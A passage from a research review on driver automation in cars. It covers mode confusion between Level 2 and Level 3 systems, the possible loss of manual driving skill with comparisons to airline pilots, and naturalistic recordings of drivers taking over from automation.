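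Some drivers do not know which systems their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a catalogue of models, came with both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane-keeping assistance. They were often confident when they were wrong. They made more mistakes about lane keeping, yet 77.5% were "very" or "fully" confident of their answer about it, compared with 73.4% for cruise control.

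Owners of newer cars were more often right about lane keeping, with about 61% correct among those with a 2021 model and more than 90% among those with a 2025 model. People who were right and confident most often said they had used the system, while those who were wrong and unsure were more likely to say they had never tried it.

Every car in the sample should have had both systems, so the study could detect drivers who didn't know about a system their car had, but not drivers who believed their car had a system it lacked. The second error is probably more dangerous. Mohammad and colleagues also relied on the catalogue without inspecting the cars, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the records.

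### Errors on the road

*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied how people use several driving modes in real traffic. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a Gothenburg city highway at up to 80 km/h. They could drive by hand, use a Level 2 system whenever they liked, or use a Level 3 system, which was available on certain stretches for about eight minutes in each direction.

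A person hidden in the back seat simulated the Level 3 system by taking over the driving, while a second operator controlled the dashboard display. The researchers explained both systems beforehand, and all the participants already had adaptive cruise control in their own cars.

| What the driver did | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
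| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Drivers also tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available.

The confusion after takeover requests is the clearest case of a false belief about the mode. The car always went from Level 3 to manual driving, but two of the three confused drivers had been using Level 2 beforehand and expected the car to return to it. A driver with that expectation could take the wheel, then loosen her grip and wait for steering help that the car no longer provided. All three cases happened at a driver's first takeover request, so a little experience may have been enough to correct the mistake.

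Accidental switch-offs remained a problem for longer. Drivers pressed the brake or held down the accelerator without realising that this would end Level 2. They noticed only after a while that it had ended, and some did it again because they never worked out the cause. A louder signal might not solve this, since drivers in Wilson and colleagues' Tesla trial missed an accidental switch-off even though a sound accompanied the visual cue.

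Hands-off driving in Level 2 is harder to interpret. In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test what the car would do. In the other nine, the drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, misunderstood the instructions, or got used to letting go a few minutes earlier. In the Delft survey, by contrast, almost everyone said they would hold the wheel in Level 2.

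Having two automated modes may contribute to mode confusion. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when they had only Level 2. Sarter and Woods had recommended fewer and simpler modes for aircraft, though they recognised that commercial pressure tends to add more.

In *Mind Over Matter*, a second analysis of the same drives, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) counted 25 cases of mode confusion among eight drivers and attributed 24 of them to a misunderstanding of what each system was for. One driver who kept switching between the systems said, "I'm trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems."

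Each participant had used two dashboard designs, an older one and a redesign meant to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Ten of the 25 cases happened with the older design and 15 with the redesign. Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers' prior beliefs matter more than the display. Their result does show that this redesign didn't solve the problem, but another design might have worked better. They also found that drivers misunderstood what Levels 2 and 3 are for in nearly every case, which is unsurprising because such a misunderstanding is close to what they meant by mode confusion.

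Two other drivers responded to a takeover request by shifting their hands on the wheel, but they needed to press two buttons to take control. They seem to have taken the request as a reminder to hold the wheel properly, which would have been a reasonable interpretation in Level 2.

### Tests of a production car

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested whether a car already on sale, the BMW 740d, could cause such errors. The car had manual driving, several kinds of driver assistance, a hands-free Level 2 mode and a Level 3 mode for traffic jams. The researchers used the owner's manual to map the modes and the actions that switched between them, then checked parts of the map by driving the car near Düsseldorf in 2025.

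The manual and the car did not always match. The testers expected from the manual that the hands-free mode would come on automatically when conditions allowed. Instead, the dashboard showed that the mode was "ready", and it came on only when the driver let go of the wheel. The manual also described green lights on the steering wheel for the Level 2 modes, but the wheel lit up only for takeover requests, even though the testers had enabled these lights. The manual was also unclear about which mode would follow Level 3, the same point that confused drivers in Gothenburg.

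In the most striking event, the traffic ahead sped up a few seconds after a driver had switched on Level 3. This took the car outside its operational design domain, and it issued a takeover request. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond because he was touching the wheel too lightly for it to detect his grip. Once he held the wheel firmly, he could drive away.

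The car worked as designed. Under the United Nations rule for Level 3 motorway systems, pressing the accelerator ends automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel, so that an accidental press cannot end it. But pressing the accelerator was natural in accelerating traffic, and the driver reasonably thought he had taken over. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that an audible prompt to grip the wheel would have helped. A survey would probably have missed this problem, since only 4% of the Delft respondents said they would respond to a takeover request by pressing the accelerator.

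In another test, the car displayed the message "Personal Pilot ending soon", with no countdown, as it approached roadworks. The driver took it as an early reminder. When the takeover request followed, he was watching the road and responded promptly, but someone reading a phone might have missed the message or assumed there was plenty of time.

These tests show that a design can mislead even people who have studied the manual. They are weak evidence of how many owners it misleads, because only a few testers drove the car and they were looking for problems.

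### How to tell whether a driver is confused

Mode confusion is a belief, so researchers have to infer it from what drivers say and do, which can differ. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, 15% of the pilots who had left the autothrottle on could correctly describe its settings afterwards. A questionnaire would have recorded that these pilots understood the system, although they had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it.

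Behaviour can be just as misleading. A driver who keeps her hands on the wheel in Level 3 may think she is in Level 2, or she may know the mode and not trust it. Some of the Gothenburg drivers believed they were legally responsible whatever the car was doing. A slow response to a takeover request might come from confusion, but it could also come from tiredness or distraction.

Eye-tracking has a similar weakness. A driver may look at the mode symbol and misread it, or never look at it but know from the feel of the wheel that the car is steering. Heart rate and other signs of stress can rise with confusion, and also in heavy traffic.

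Asking people to think aloud helps distinguish these cases. Novakazi and colleagues matched each driver's comments to the video and then to an interview after the drive. This let them exclude people who were deliberately testing the car, for example by accelerating to see whether they could override it. They still had to choose one main cause for each error, even when several seemed involved.

Talking about the mode can also change what a driver knows about it. In Wilson and colleagues' study, the researchers' prompts often made drivers realize they were wrong about the mode. Without the prompts, drivers might have stayed confused longer, or noticed only when the car failed to steer or slow down. A study with frequent questions will therefore tend to find many short episodes of confusion, while a study without them will miss any that end before the driver does something unusual.

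Combining methods gives the best evidence. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe an approach by Kurpiers and colleagues that tests drivers' knowledge of the modes with a questionnaire and compares it with their gaze and driving. If a driver knows the rules for Level 2 but behaves as if the car were in Level 3, she is more likely to have missed a change of mode than to have lacked instruction. This approach takes much more time than a survey, so researchers can study fewer people.

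### From errors to crashes

The study shows that these errors occur among ordinary people who have just heard an explanation of the system, but 16 drivers are too few to show how common the errors are. Five of the 16 (31%) took their hands off the wheel in Level 2. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%. They were also using an unfamiliar car with researchers on board. An owner with a year's experience might make fewer errors, or might have formed a wrong belief that nothing had yet corrected.

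A small trial provides almost no information about crash rates. Sixteen 45-minute drives total 12 hours, and 12 hours without a crash would be statistically compatible with any rate from zero to one crash every four hours, which would be extremely dangerous.

The large surveys estimate beliefs more precisely, but a false belief causes harm only if several other things go wrong. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of a driver who presses the wrong button, thinks she has switched on a hands-free system, and lets go of the wheel. The car then drifts into the next lane and hits another vehicle. Suppose that one in ten drivers confused in this way lets go, and that one in 100 of those hits something before noticing the mistake. A thousand episodes of confusion would then cause one collision, or five if half of the drivers let go.

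Those proportions are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. TNO's researchers studied confusion but did not calculate the risk of a crash. Investigators can examine crashes in which a driver misunderstood or overrode the automation, but their files don't include the times a confused driver noticed the mistake and carried on.

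## Evidence on the loss of driving skill

A driver who knows she is in charge and has plenty of time to take over can still drive badly if she is out of practice. Bainbridge's argument implies that automation will leave drivers out of practice. Simulator experiments have found that people drive differently just after a period of automated driving, and some owners of cars with automation say they have become worse at parts of driving. Neither finding establishes skill fade, because a temporary change or a new habit could produce the same behaviour. The best long-run evidence comes from airline pilots, whose work differs from driving in important ways.

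### Four effects that look alike

Worse manual driving after automation can have at least four causes, which develop over different periods and need different remedies.

| Effect | When it develops | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carryover effect | During a single trip | A driver leaves a tightly spaced convoy and follows the next car too closely | A few minutes of manual driving |
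| Changed habit | Over days or weeks | She stops looking over her shoulder because a warning light does the checking | Deciding to look again, and remembering to |
| Skill fade | Over months or years | She can no longer judge a gap when merging at speed | Practice |
| Skill never acquired | While learning to drive | She never learned to judge the gap, because the car always did it | Teaching from the beginning |

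Findings also depend on which skill a researcher measures, because a driver can lose one and keep another. Vehicle handling means steering, braking and holding a steady speed. Hazard perception means noticing that a situation is about to become dangerous, and judgement means choosing a sensible response, such as leaving a longer gap in rain. A driver who follows too closely, for example, may handle the car perfectly but have poor judgement about following distance.

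### Following distance after automated driving

Time headway is the time gap between a vehicle and the one ahead. At 100 km/h, a headway of one second is about 28 metres. Shorter headways leave less time to react if the car in front brakes, so researchers often use headway to measure how much risk a driver accepts.

*Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) built on a 2014 German experiment about automated convoys, in which vehicles drive very close together to save fuel. In that experiment, 19 people followed a car in a simulator for 12 km by hand, 33 km under automation, and another 12 km by hand. The car ahead travelled at 100 km/h, and during the automated stretch the system kept a headway of only 0.3 seconds, or about 8 metres.

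Drivers chose an average headway of 2.7 seconds before the automated stretch and 2.1 seconds after it, a drop from about 75 metres to 58. Some followed as closely as half a second. The gap then widened steadily, returning to its level just before automation after about 10 km, or six minutes.

Another 22 people drove the whole distance by hand. Their headways grew as the drive went on, so time at the wheel does not explain why the first group's headways shrank. The researchers added this comparison group later, at a different university, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

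Weaving also increased, both among drivers who had used the automation and among those who drove by hand throughout, and the two groups did not differ significantly. In the automation group, the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, a common measure of weaving, rose from 18 to 22 centimetres. The long, dull drive probably caused the increase, rather than the automation.

Drivers may have kept shorter headways because their sense of distance had shifted. After 20 minutes at 8 metres, a gap of 50 metres looks generous, much as 50 km/h feels slow after an hour on the motorway. They may also have learned that nothing bad happened at close range. In either case, they could presumably have kept a longer gap if asked, so they had not lost an ability.

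Louw and colleagues, at the University of Leeds, tested whether the gap that automation keeps to the car ahead affects the gap drivers choose afterwards. They analysed data from 28 people in a moving simulator on an urban road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. Each person first followed a car while driving manually. The automation then followed cars at a headway of 1.5 seconds in one run and 0.5 seconds in the other, and the driver took over after each automated stretch. Fifteen people were free to watch the road, as at Level 2, while 13 did a visual task on a touchscreen, as at Level 3.

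Average headway fell from 3.78 seconds in the opening manual drive to 2.7 seconds after automation. It fell by 1.25 seconds after the system had kept a short gap and by 0.9 seconds after it had kept a longer one. Headway also shortened more when drivers took over with a car already in front of them than when they caught up with a new one. Whether drivers watched the road or did a touchscreen task made no detectable difference, perhaps because those doing the task still glimpsed the car ahead.

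This experiment had no group that drove manually throughout, and the manual baseline drive always came first. People unfamiliar with a simulator may begin cautiously and follow more closely as they relax. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline headway was longer than the 1.2 to 2.5 seconds they say most people keep on real roads. The difference in headway between the two automated conditions was 0.35 seconds, about a third of the total drop. This difference is more trustworthy because the researchers varied the order of those conditions.

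Drivers did not notice the change in themselves. Most considered the 0.5-second gap unsafe, and 92% said they had not copied it. After the run with the longer gap, drivers who agreed more strongly that automation had changed their driving tended to have changed it less.

The German drivers' quick recovery suggests a carryover effect. Louw and colleagues also cite a study on real roads in which people followed more closely after using adaptive cruise control, so the effect probably occurs outside simulators too. They consider the consequences of using automation for weeks or months an open question.

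### Three days with lane keeping

In a longer experiment at the University of Washington, 48 people completed eight simulator drives on three days within a week (Miller, 2018, *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*). Thirty of them drove by hand for the first two drives, with a lane-keeping system for the next four, and by hand again for the last two. They used the system, which helped only with steering, for about 80 minutes in total. The other 18 formed a comparison group and drove by hand every time.

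In all but the first and last drives, participants also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as finding a song or dialling a number. The second and seventh drives therefore make a fair comparison, because everyone drove by hand and used the screen in both.

Miller's statistical model implies that the lane-keeping group weaved about 28% more in the seventh drive than in the second, after allowing for the change in the control group. On straight roads, the increase was about three inches (8 cm). By the same comparison, time to collision with the car ahead was about 36% shorter, although the system had never controlled speed or following distance.

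The group's glances at the touchscreen also grew longer, while those of the control group hardly changed.

| Glances at the touchscreen | Lane-keeping group, before | Lane-keeping group, after | Control group, second drive | Control group, seventh drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1.54 s | 1.90 s | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Length exceeded by one glance in ten | 2.42 s | 3.01 s | 2.26 s | 2.20 s |
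| Share of glances classed as long | 22% | 36% | 19% | 19% |

Both groups spent less total time looking away from the road per task as they got used to the screen. The people who had used lane keeping took fewer but longer looks, which are more dangerous because the road ahead can change more during each one.

Manual driving also seemed to take more effort than before. Participants had to press a button whenever a small motor vibrated against their skin, and a slow response suggested that driving and using the touchscreen were taking up their attention. The control group's responses got faster over the week. The group that had used lane keeping responded more slowly and missed more vibrations once they had to drive without it.

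Longer glances could have caused some of the weaving, since a car drifts while its driver is looking at a screen, but some of it came from a change in steering itself. People did no touchscreen tasks in the final drive, and the lane-keeping group still weaved about 20% more than in the first, again allowing for the control group. Time to collision was still about 16% shorter in the final drive, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

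These people had held a licence for about 20 years on average, so they're unlikely to have forgotten how to steer after 80 minutes of assistance. More plausibly, they had begun to divide their attention differently and needed time to change back. Miller found that driving deteriorated more among those who trusted the system most, who also tended to have riskier driving habits already. The experiment measured carryover and perhaps the start of a habit, but it was far too short to measure skill fade.

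### What drivers say about their own skill

Much of what is known about periods longer than a week comes from asking people. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports on hour-long telephone interviews with 60 Australians aged 19 to 78. All drove cars with at least three assistance features, ranging from reversing cameras to lane keeping, and had driven their current car for an average of 2.3 years.

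Several participants described losing skill or confidence, mostly in parking. One man said that when a garage lent his wife a car without a camera, she could no longer reverse into a space as she used to. Another participant could not imagine parking without a camera. A woman who borrowed her son's car forgot that it had no parking sensors and braked just short of a pole. One driver who was used to blind-spot lights took the lack of a signal in cars without them to mean that nothing was there.

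The last two cases look more like habit than lost ability. A driver who waits for a beep in a car that doesn't give one may judge distances well once she remembers to look. The woman with the borrowed car is a better candidate for skill fade, because she knew it had no camera and still had trouble. A few days of practice would help show which it was. If she recovered after one or two attempts, the trouble was mainly habit.

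Parking aids are a poor guide to automated driving because a camera gives the driver information but does not steer or brake. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios conclude that long-term reliance can degrade manual driving, but their interviews support this mainly for parking. Participants' remarks about adaptive cruise control were mostly about laziness, speed and inattention while it was running.

Nobody tested the participants' driving, so their accounts cannot show how much skill they lost or whether age or a larger car caused the loss. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios note that people may misremember or give answers that make them look good, and that only one researcher coded the transcripts. They do not report how many of the 60 participants described a loss of skill. They asked about trust, changes in use, and advantages and disadvantages, so a participant who never mentioned skill may still have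 lost some.

People also tend to overrate their own skill. Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010) describes 30 airline pilots who performed five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the American certification standard on all five. If drivers are similar, interviews will miss many of those whose skill has declined.

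The few other studies of longer use have mixed results. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a month-long study in which drivers came to understand and respond to a collision-avoidance system better. They also cite a 2014 study of people experienced with adaptive cruise control, which they say found no significant change in speed or headway. Louw and colleagues describe the same study as finding longer headways and lower speeds. By either account, experience had not made those drivers follow more closely.

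### The Macquarie project

A research project at Macquarie University in Sydney is directly investigating skill decay in driving, aviation and power generation. In September 2025, the university described two publications on driving from the project, but neither measures a lasting loss of skill.

In one simulator experiment, people travelled about 6 km with or without automation. With automation, people rated their awareness of the situation more highly, but the car travelled further before they reacted to hazards. This applied both to hazards they could anticipate, such as a vehicle with its indicator on, and to surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign.

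The experiment is useful because it measured hazard perception, which studies of headway and weaving leave out. But the researchers compared people while the automation was driving, so the slower group may have been paying less attention and might have performed normally as soon as they drove by hand. To detect skill fade, researchers would have to test both groups in manual driving after a long period of use.

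The other publication, a systematic review of how drivers' understanding of automation affects their performance, recommends displays that continually show what the system is doing and its limits. That advice may help a driver take over, but it is little evidence of whether she could still drive well afterwards.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, and researchers can test them in realistic simulators. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls held up well, but they had much more trouble recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and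 recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues tested whether the same division appears among pilots who work with automation every day. Their participants were 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a full-motion simulator with different amounts of automation, sometimes without any of the usual help with steering the aircraft. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without this help in normal operations.

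The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. During the arrival, with both the autopilot and its visual steering guidance off, they strayed off course on one of 48 assigned legs. They missed seven of 48 speed assignments, compared with four when the autopilot was on, a difference that could be due to chance. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty.

The pilots did much worse when they had to do the thinking that a computer normally does. They navigated by radio beacon without the flight computer, and later dealt with faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

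| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 |
| Respect the minimum altitude on approach | 3 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 |

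Only one pilot completed the navigation without any of these errors. The pilots knew how to work the radio equipment, but their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five never checked it against the others in the cockpit.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose them if they daydream. That is plausible, but daydreaming during the test could also have caused errors directly.

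The experiment tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores to compare, so it cannot show how much any pilot's skill had declined. Many pilots might have failed some of the tasks, particularly the false airspeed readings, before automation too. The 1971 experiment did measure the same people before and after, and its similar pattern makes forgetting a more likely explanation.

### Recent practice and flying by hand

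Other research is less reassuring about handling. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a precision approach by hand without automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

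The two results may be compatible. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, while *Flying the Needles* measured smaller deviations from the ideal path. Fine control could fade well before a pilot makes an obvious mistake. But long-haul crews also perform fewer landings of any kind, so their lower accuracy is evidence about lack of practice in general rather than about automation specifically.

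According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand, even when they are allowed to practise it, because they do not want to trigger alerts in the airline's data monitoring. The same report mentions an analysis at one large airline in which 30% of pilots used too much rudder just after disconnecting the autopilot during an approach. This could be a carryover effect from automated flight, skill fade, or how those pilots had always flown.

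### Why drivers may differ from pilots

If driving skill fades in the same way as flying skill, an experienced driver who uses automation for years should still be able to steer and brake, though less smoothly. She would be more likely to have trouble anticipating what other road users will do and deciding how to respond. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the pilots in these experiments mostly forgot procedures, which driving has few of, and flying has no close equivalent to spotting a child behind a parked van.

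Drivers have some protection against skill loss that long-haul pilots lack. For example, a commuter who covers 15,000 km a year and lets the car drive 9,000 km of it on motorways still drives 6,000 km by hand, much of it in towns, where hazards are frequent. She would keep most of her general skill but lose practice at driving fast in dense traffic, which she would need to do after an urgent takeover request on a motorway.

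In other respects drivers are worse off than pilots. They lack pilots' retraining and usually have far less time to respond. No rule requires them to stay in practice, and they can go decades without a test. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots may fly in good visibility without passengers after almost two years away, but may fly on instruments only if they have practiced within the past six months.

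The aviation results apply least to new drivers. Casner and colleagues tested only pilots who had first learned to fly by hand, and warn that their findings may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on manual skills. One of the Australian interviewees made the same point about learner drivers and assistance systems, though as an opinion. None of the driving experiments tested people who had learned in a highly automated car.

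### Following drivers for years

None of these studies followed drivers for years and then tested their skill. Neither Louw and colleagues nor Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite one that did, and the longest driving study for which their reviews give a duration lasted a month. Skill fade in drivers is plausible, but these experiments do not demonstrate it or show how large it would be.

Researchers could settle whether automation erodes driving skill by lending similar new cars to experienced drivers for three years, with Level 2 steering and speed control enabled in a random half of the cars. Emergency braking would stay on in every car. The cars would record how far each person drove by hand and on which kinds of road. Comparing existing owners would be cheaper, but people who buy automation may drive differently from the start.

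Researchers would test everyone with the automation off, before the loan and once a year afterwards. Track tests could include emergency braking and holding a lane in a crosswind. Simulator tests could measure how early people notice developing hazards and which gaps they choose when merging. Crashes would be too rare to serve as the main outcome.

To separate the effects, participants would drive by hand for half an hour before the tests, long enough for a carryover effect like the one in the convoy experiment to disappear. They would also know exactly which aids were off, so that nobody waited for a warning out of habit. Those who still did worse would practise for a few days and repeat the test, to show how quickly the skill returned.

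The study would have to finish with roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would take an average driver from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. If 30% dropped out, it would have to start with about 560 in each group.

Learners would need a separate trial because they have no earlier skill to lose. Driving schools could randomly assign them to cars with or without steering and speed assistance, then test both groups in unassisted cars when they pass and again two years later. If the assisted group did worse at first but caught up with experience, that would mean it had learned more slowly. If it still did worse after two years of regular manual driving, those drivers would probably need extra teaching.

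## Observation of drivers using automation on real roads

Few researchers have followed drivers for years, but several teams have recorded them for weeks on ordinary trips. In these recordings, drivers often take over without a request from the car, and the situation often gets more dangerous for a second or so afterwards. Some drivers eat, groom themselves or use screens more with a Level 2 system on, although other studies find that drivers work harder or watch the road more. Crash records do not yet show whether the net effect is good or bad.

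### What drivers do when nobody sets the task

In a naturalistic study, people drive as they normally do. Researchers install cameras and sensors in the car or download data it already logs, such as its speed, pedal and steering movements, and whether the automation is on.

On real roads, drivers decide whether to switch the automation on, what else to do while it is on and when to take over, and an experiment built around a takeover request would miss these decisions. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, mostly men recruited from online Tesla communities. These drivers said they took over when they expected the car to fail or when it steered erratically, but also to spare their passengers discomfort or avoid annoying other drivers.

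Naturalistic studies are hard to interpret because drivers choose when to use automation. In a hypothetical example, a driver uses her phone 20% of the time in light traffic and 5% of the time in heavy traffic, whether or not the automation is on. If 80% of her automated driving but only 30% of her manual driving is in light traffic, she will use her phone for 17% of her automated driving and 9.5% of her manual driving. Automation will appear to have nearly doubled her phone use, although the difference is entirely due to traffic.

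### Takeovers without a request

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switches off to ten seconds after, and combines video of the road ahead with signals from the car.

Wang and Zhou's team at the University of South Florida made some of the recordings around Tampa. Volunteers contributed the others using openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that can either drive the car or just record while the factory system drives. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips.

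In 60% of the clips, the takeover was routine, with the driver turning, changing lanes, or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these clips, along with unclear cases, and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following traffic.

When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is weak evidence that they stepped in early. Pressing the brake usually switches the system off, so the two events are often almost simultaneous. Laboratory takeover times are measured from a takeover request, so they have no direct equivalent here.

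In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In events where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

### Why danger can peak after the driver takes over

Time to collision equals the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*, so it falls by one second every second if neither car changes speed. Braking reduces the closing speed, but the gap keeps shrinking in the meantime. Wang and Zhou express the balance as

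change in time to collision per second = −1 + *sb*/*c*²

where *b* is how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead. Time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. Since braking takes time to build up, the danger can keep growing after the driver has responded.

Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The car ahead holds its speed. The driver behind starts braking just as the automation switches off, and her deceleration increases by 2 m/s² every second.

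| Time after disengagement | Deceleration | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s² | 40.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 35.0 m | 9.8 m/s | 3.6 s |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m/s² | 30.3 m | 9.0 m/s | 3.4 s |
| 1.3 s | 2.6 m/s² | 27.7 m | 8.3 m/s | 3.3 s |
| 2.0 s | 4.0 m/s² | 22.7 m | 6.0 m/s | 3.8 s |
| 3.0 s | 6.0 m/s² | 19.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 19.0 s |

Although the driver brakes throughout, time to collision falls for about the first 1.3 seconds, and the cars keep getting closer for almost two seconds after that.

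The 1.2 seconds that Wang and Zhou found is the low point of an average curve, so it does not measure anyone's reaction time. It also does not show that taking over caused the danger. Drivers often take over because the gap is closing, and the gap will then usually shrink further before it widens. Nobody knows what would have happened if these drivers had left the system on. But the pattern gives manufacturers a reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready to help while the driver's braking builds up.

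Wang and Zhou also examined what might prompt drivers to step in. They first modelled how people brake after taking over. In their model, braking is proportional to looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap:

braking = 3.21 × *v*^0.74 × *s*^−0.22 × looming

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, and the gap and looming are those of about a third of a second earlier. At 90 km/h, with the gap and closing speed at the start of the example, the formula gives a deceleration of about 3.9 m/s².

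They then used the model to predict how a human driver would have handled each second of automated driving. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster than the model predicted. When looming exceeded the prediction by 0.01, about the difference between a time to collision of 10 seconds and one of 9.1, the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second were 20% higher. Adding this measure improved predictions only slightly, but the result fits what the Tesla users said about stepping in when they expected the car to fail.

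The team also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. These cases resemble silent failures, though the recordings cannot show whether the factory system itself had missed the vehicle.

The drivers in ADAS-TO were largely self-selected. People who install recording equipment and share their data probably know more about automation than typical owners. Some drivers contributed far more clips than others. Every clip contains a takeover, so the collection leaves out cases where a driver should have taken over but did not. The video shows only the road ahead, so researchers cannot tell from it whether a driver had been looking at a phone.

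### Four weeks with a Volvo

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put cameras inside a Volvo S90 that ten volunteers drove for four weeks (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The researchers then found errors in the coding of the video and recoded all of it, which raised the first figure to more than three times and the second to 17 times.

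In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analysed the same ten drivers again. In the last two weeks, the odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist were 17.4 times as high as in manual driving and 9.55 times as high as with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks. The odds of doing something else with the eyes and hands, such as eating or using a screen, were 3.28 times as high as in the first two weeks, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 11.2).

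These ratios also rest on very little driving. The analysis covered motorway-type roads at more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and left out footage that was too dark to code. In the last two weeks, all ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for one hour of that footage, and had their hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes. One or two drivers could account for most of that hands-off time.

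*Rinse and repeat* added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. The table shows the share of time each group spent on other tasks requiring their eyes and hands.

| Group | Pilot Assist footage | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 2.6 hours | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (ten drivers) | 3.0 hours | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
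| C (nine drivers) | 25.9 hours | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously and then relaxed in different ways. Group B almost never let go of the wheel but spent much more time on things like eating and grooming. From the start, group C spent about a third of its Pilot Assist time on other tasks, roughly twice its share in manual driving.

The researchers cannot say why group C differed. Volvo had updated the software twice by then, changing the steering support and the warnings. Group C's members also drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups' training emphasised its limits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that people may relax sooner if they often drive in conditions the system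 handles well.

Group C supplied more than 80% of the Pilot Assist footage, so its results deserve the most weight. They support the view that drivers do more things unrelated to driving when Level 2 automation is on, but not that this behavior keeps increasing over a month. The difference from manual driving was statistically clear only in the first two weeks.

A driver who has owned the car for a month may also have used the automation very little. Klauer, Han and colleagues, who studied adaptation in two other naturalistic databases, classed the first three hours of Level 2 use as the "immediate" phase. The analysed footage averages only 16 minutes of Pilot Assist per driver in group A and about three hours in group C.

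### Evidence that drivers stay engaged

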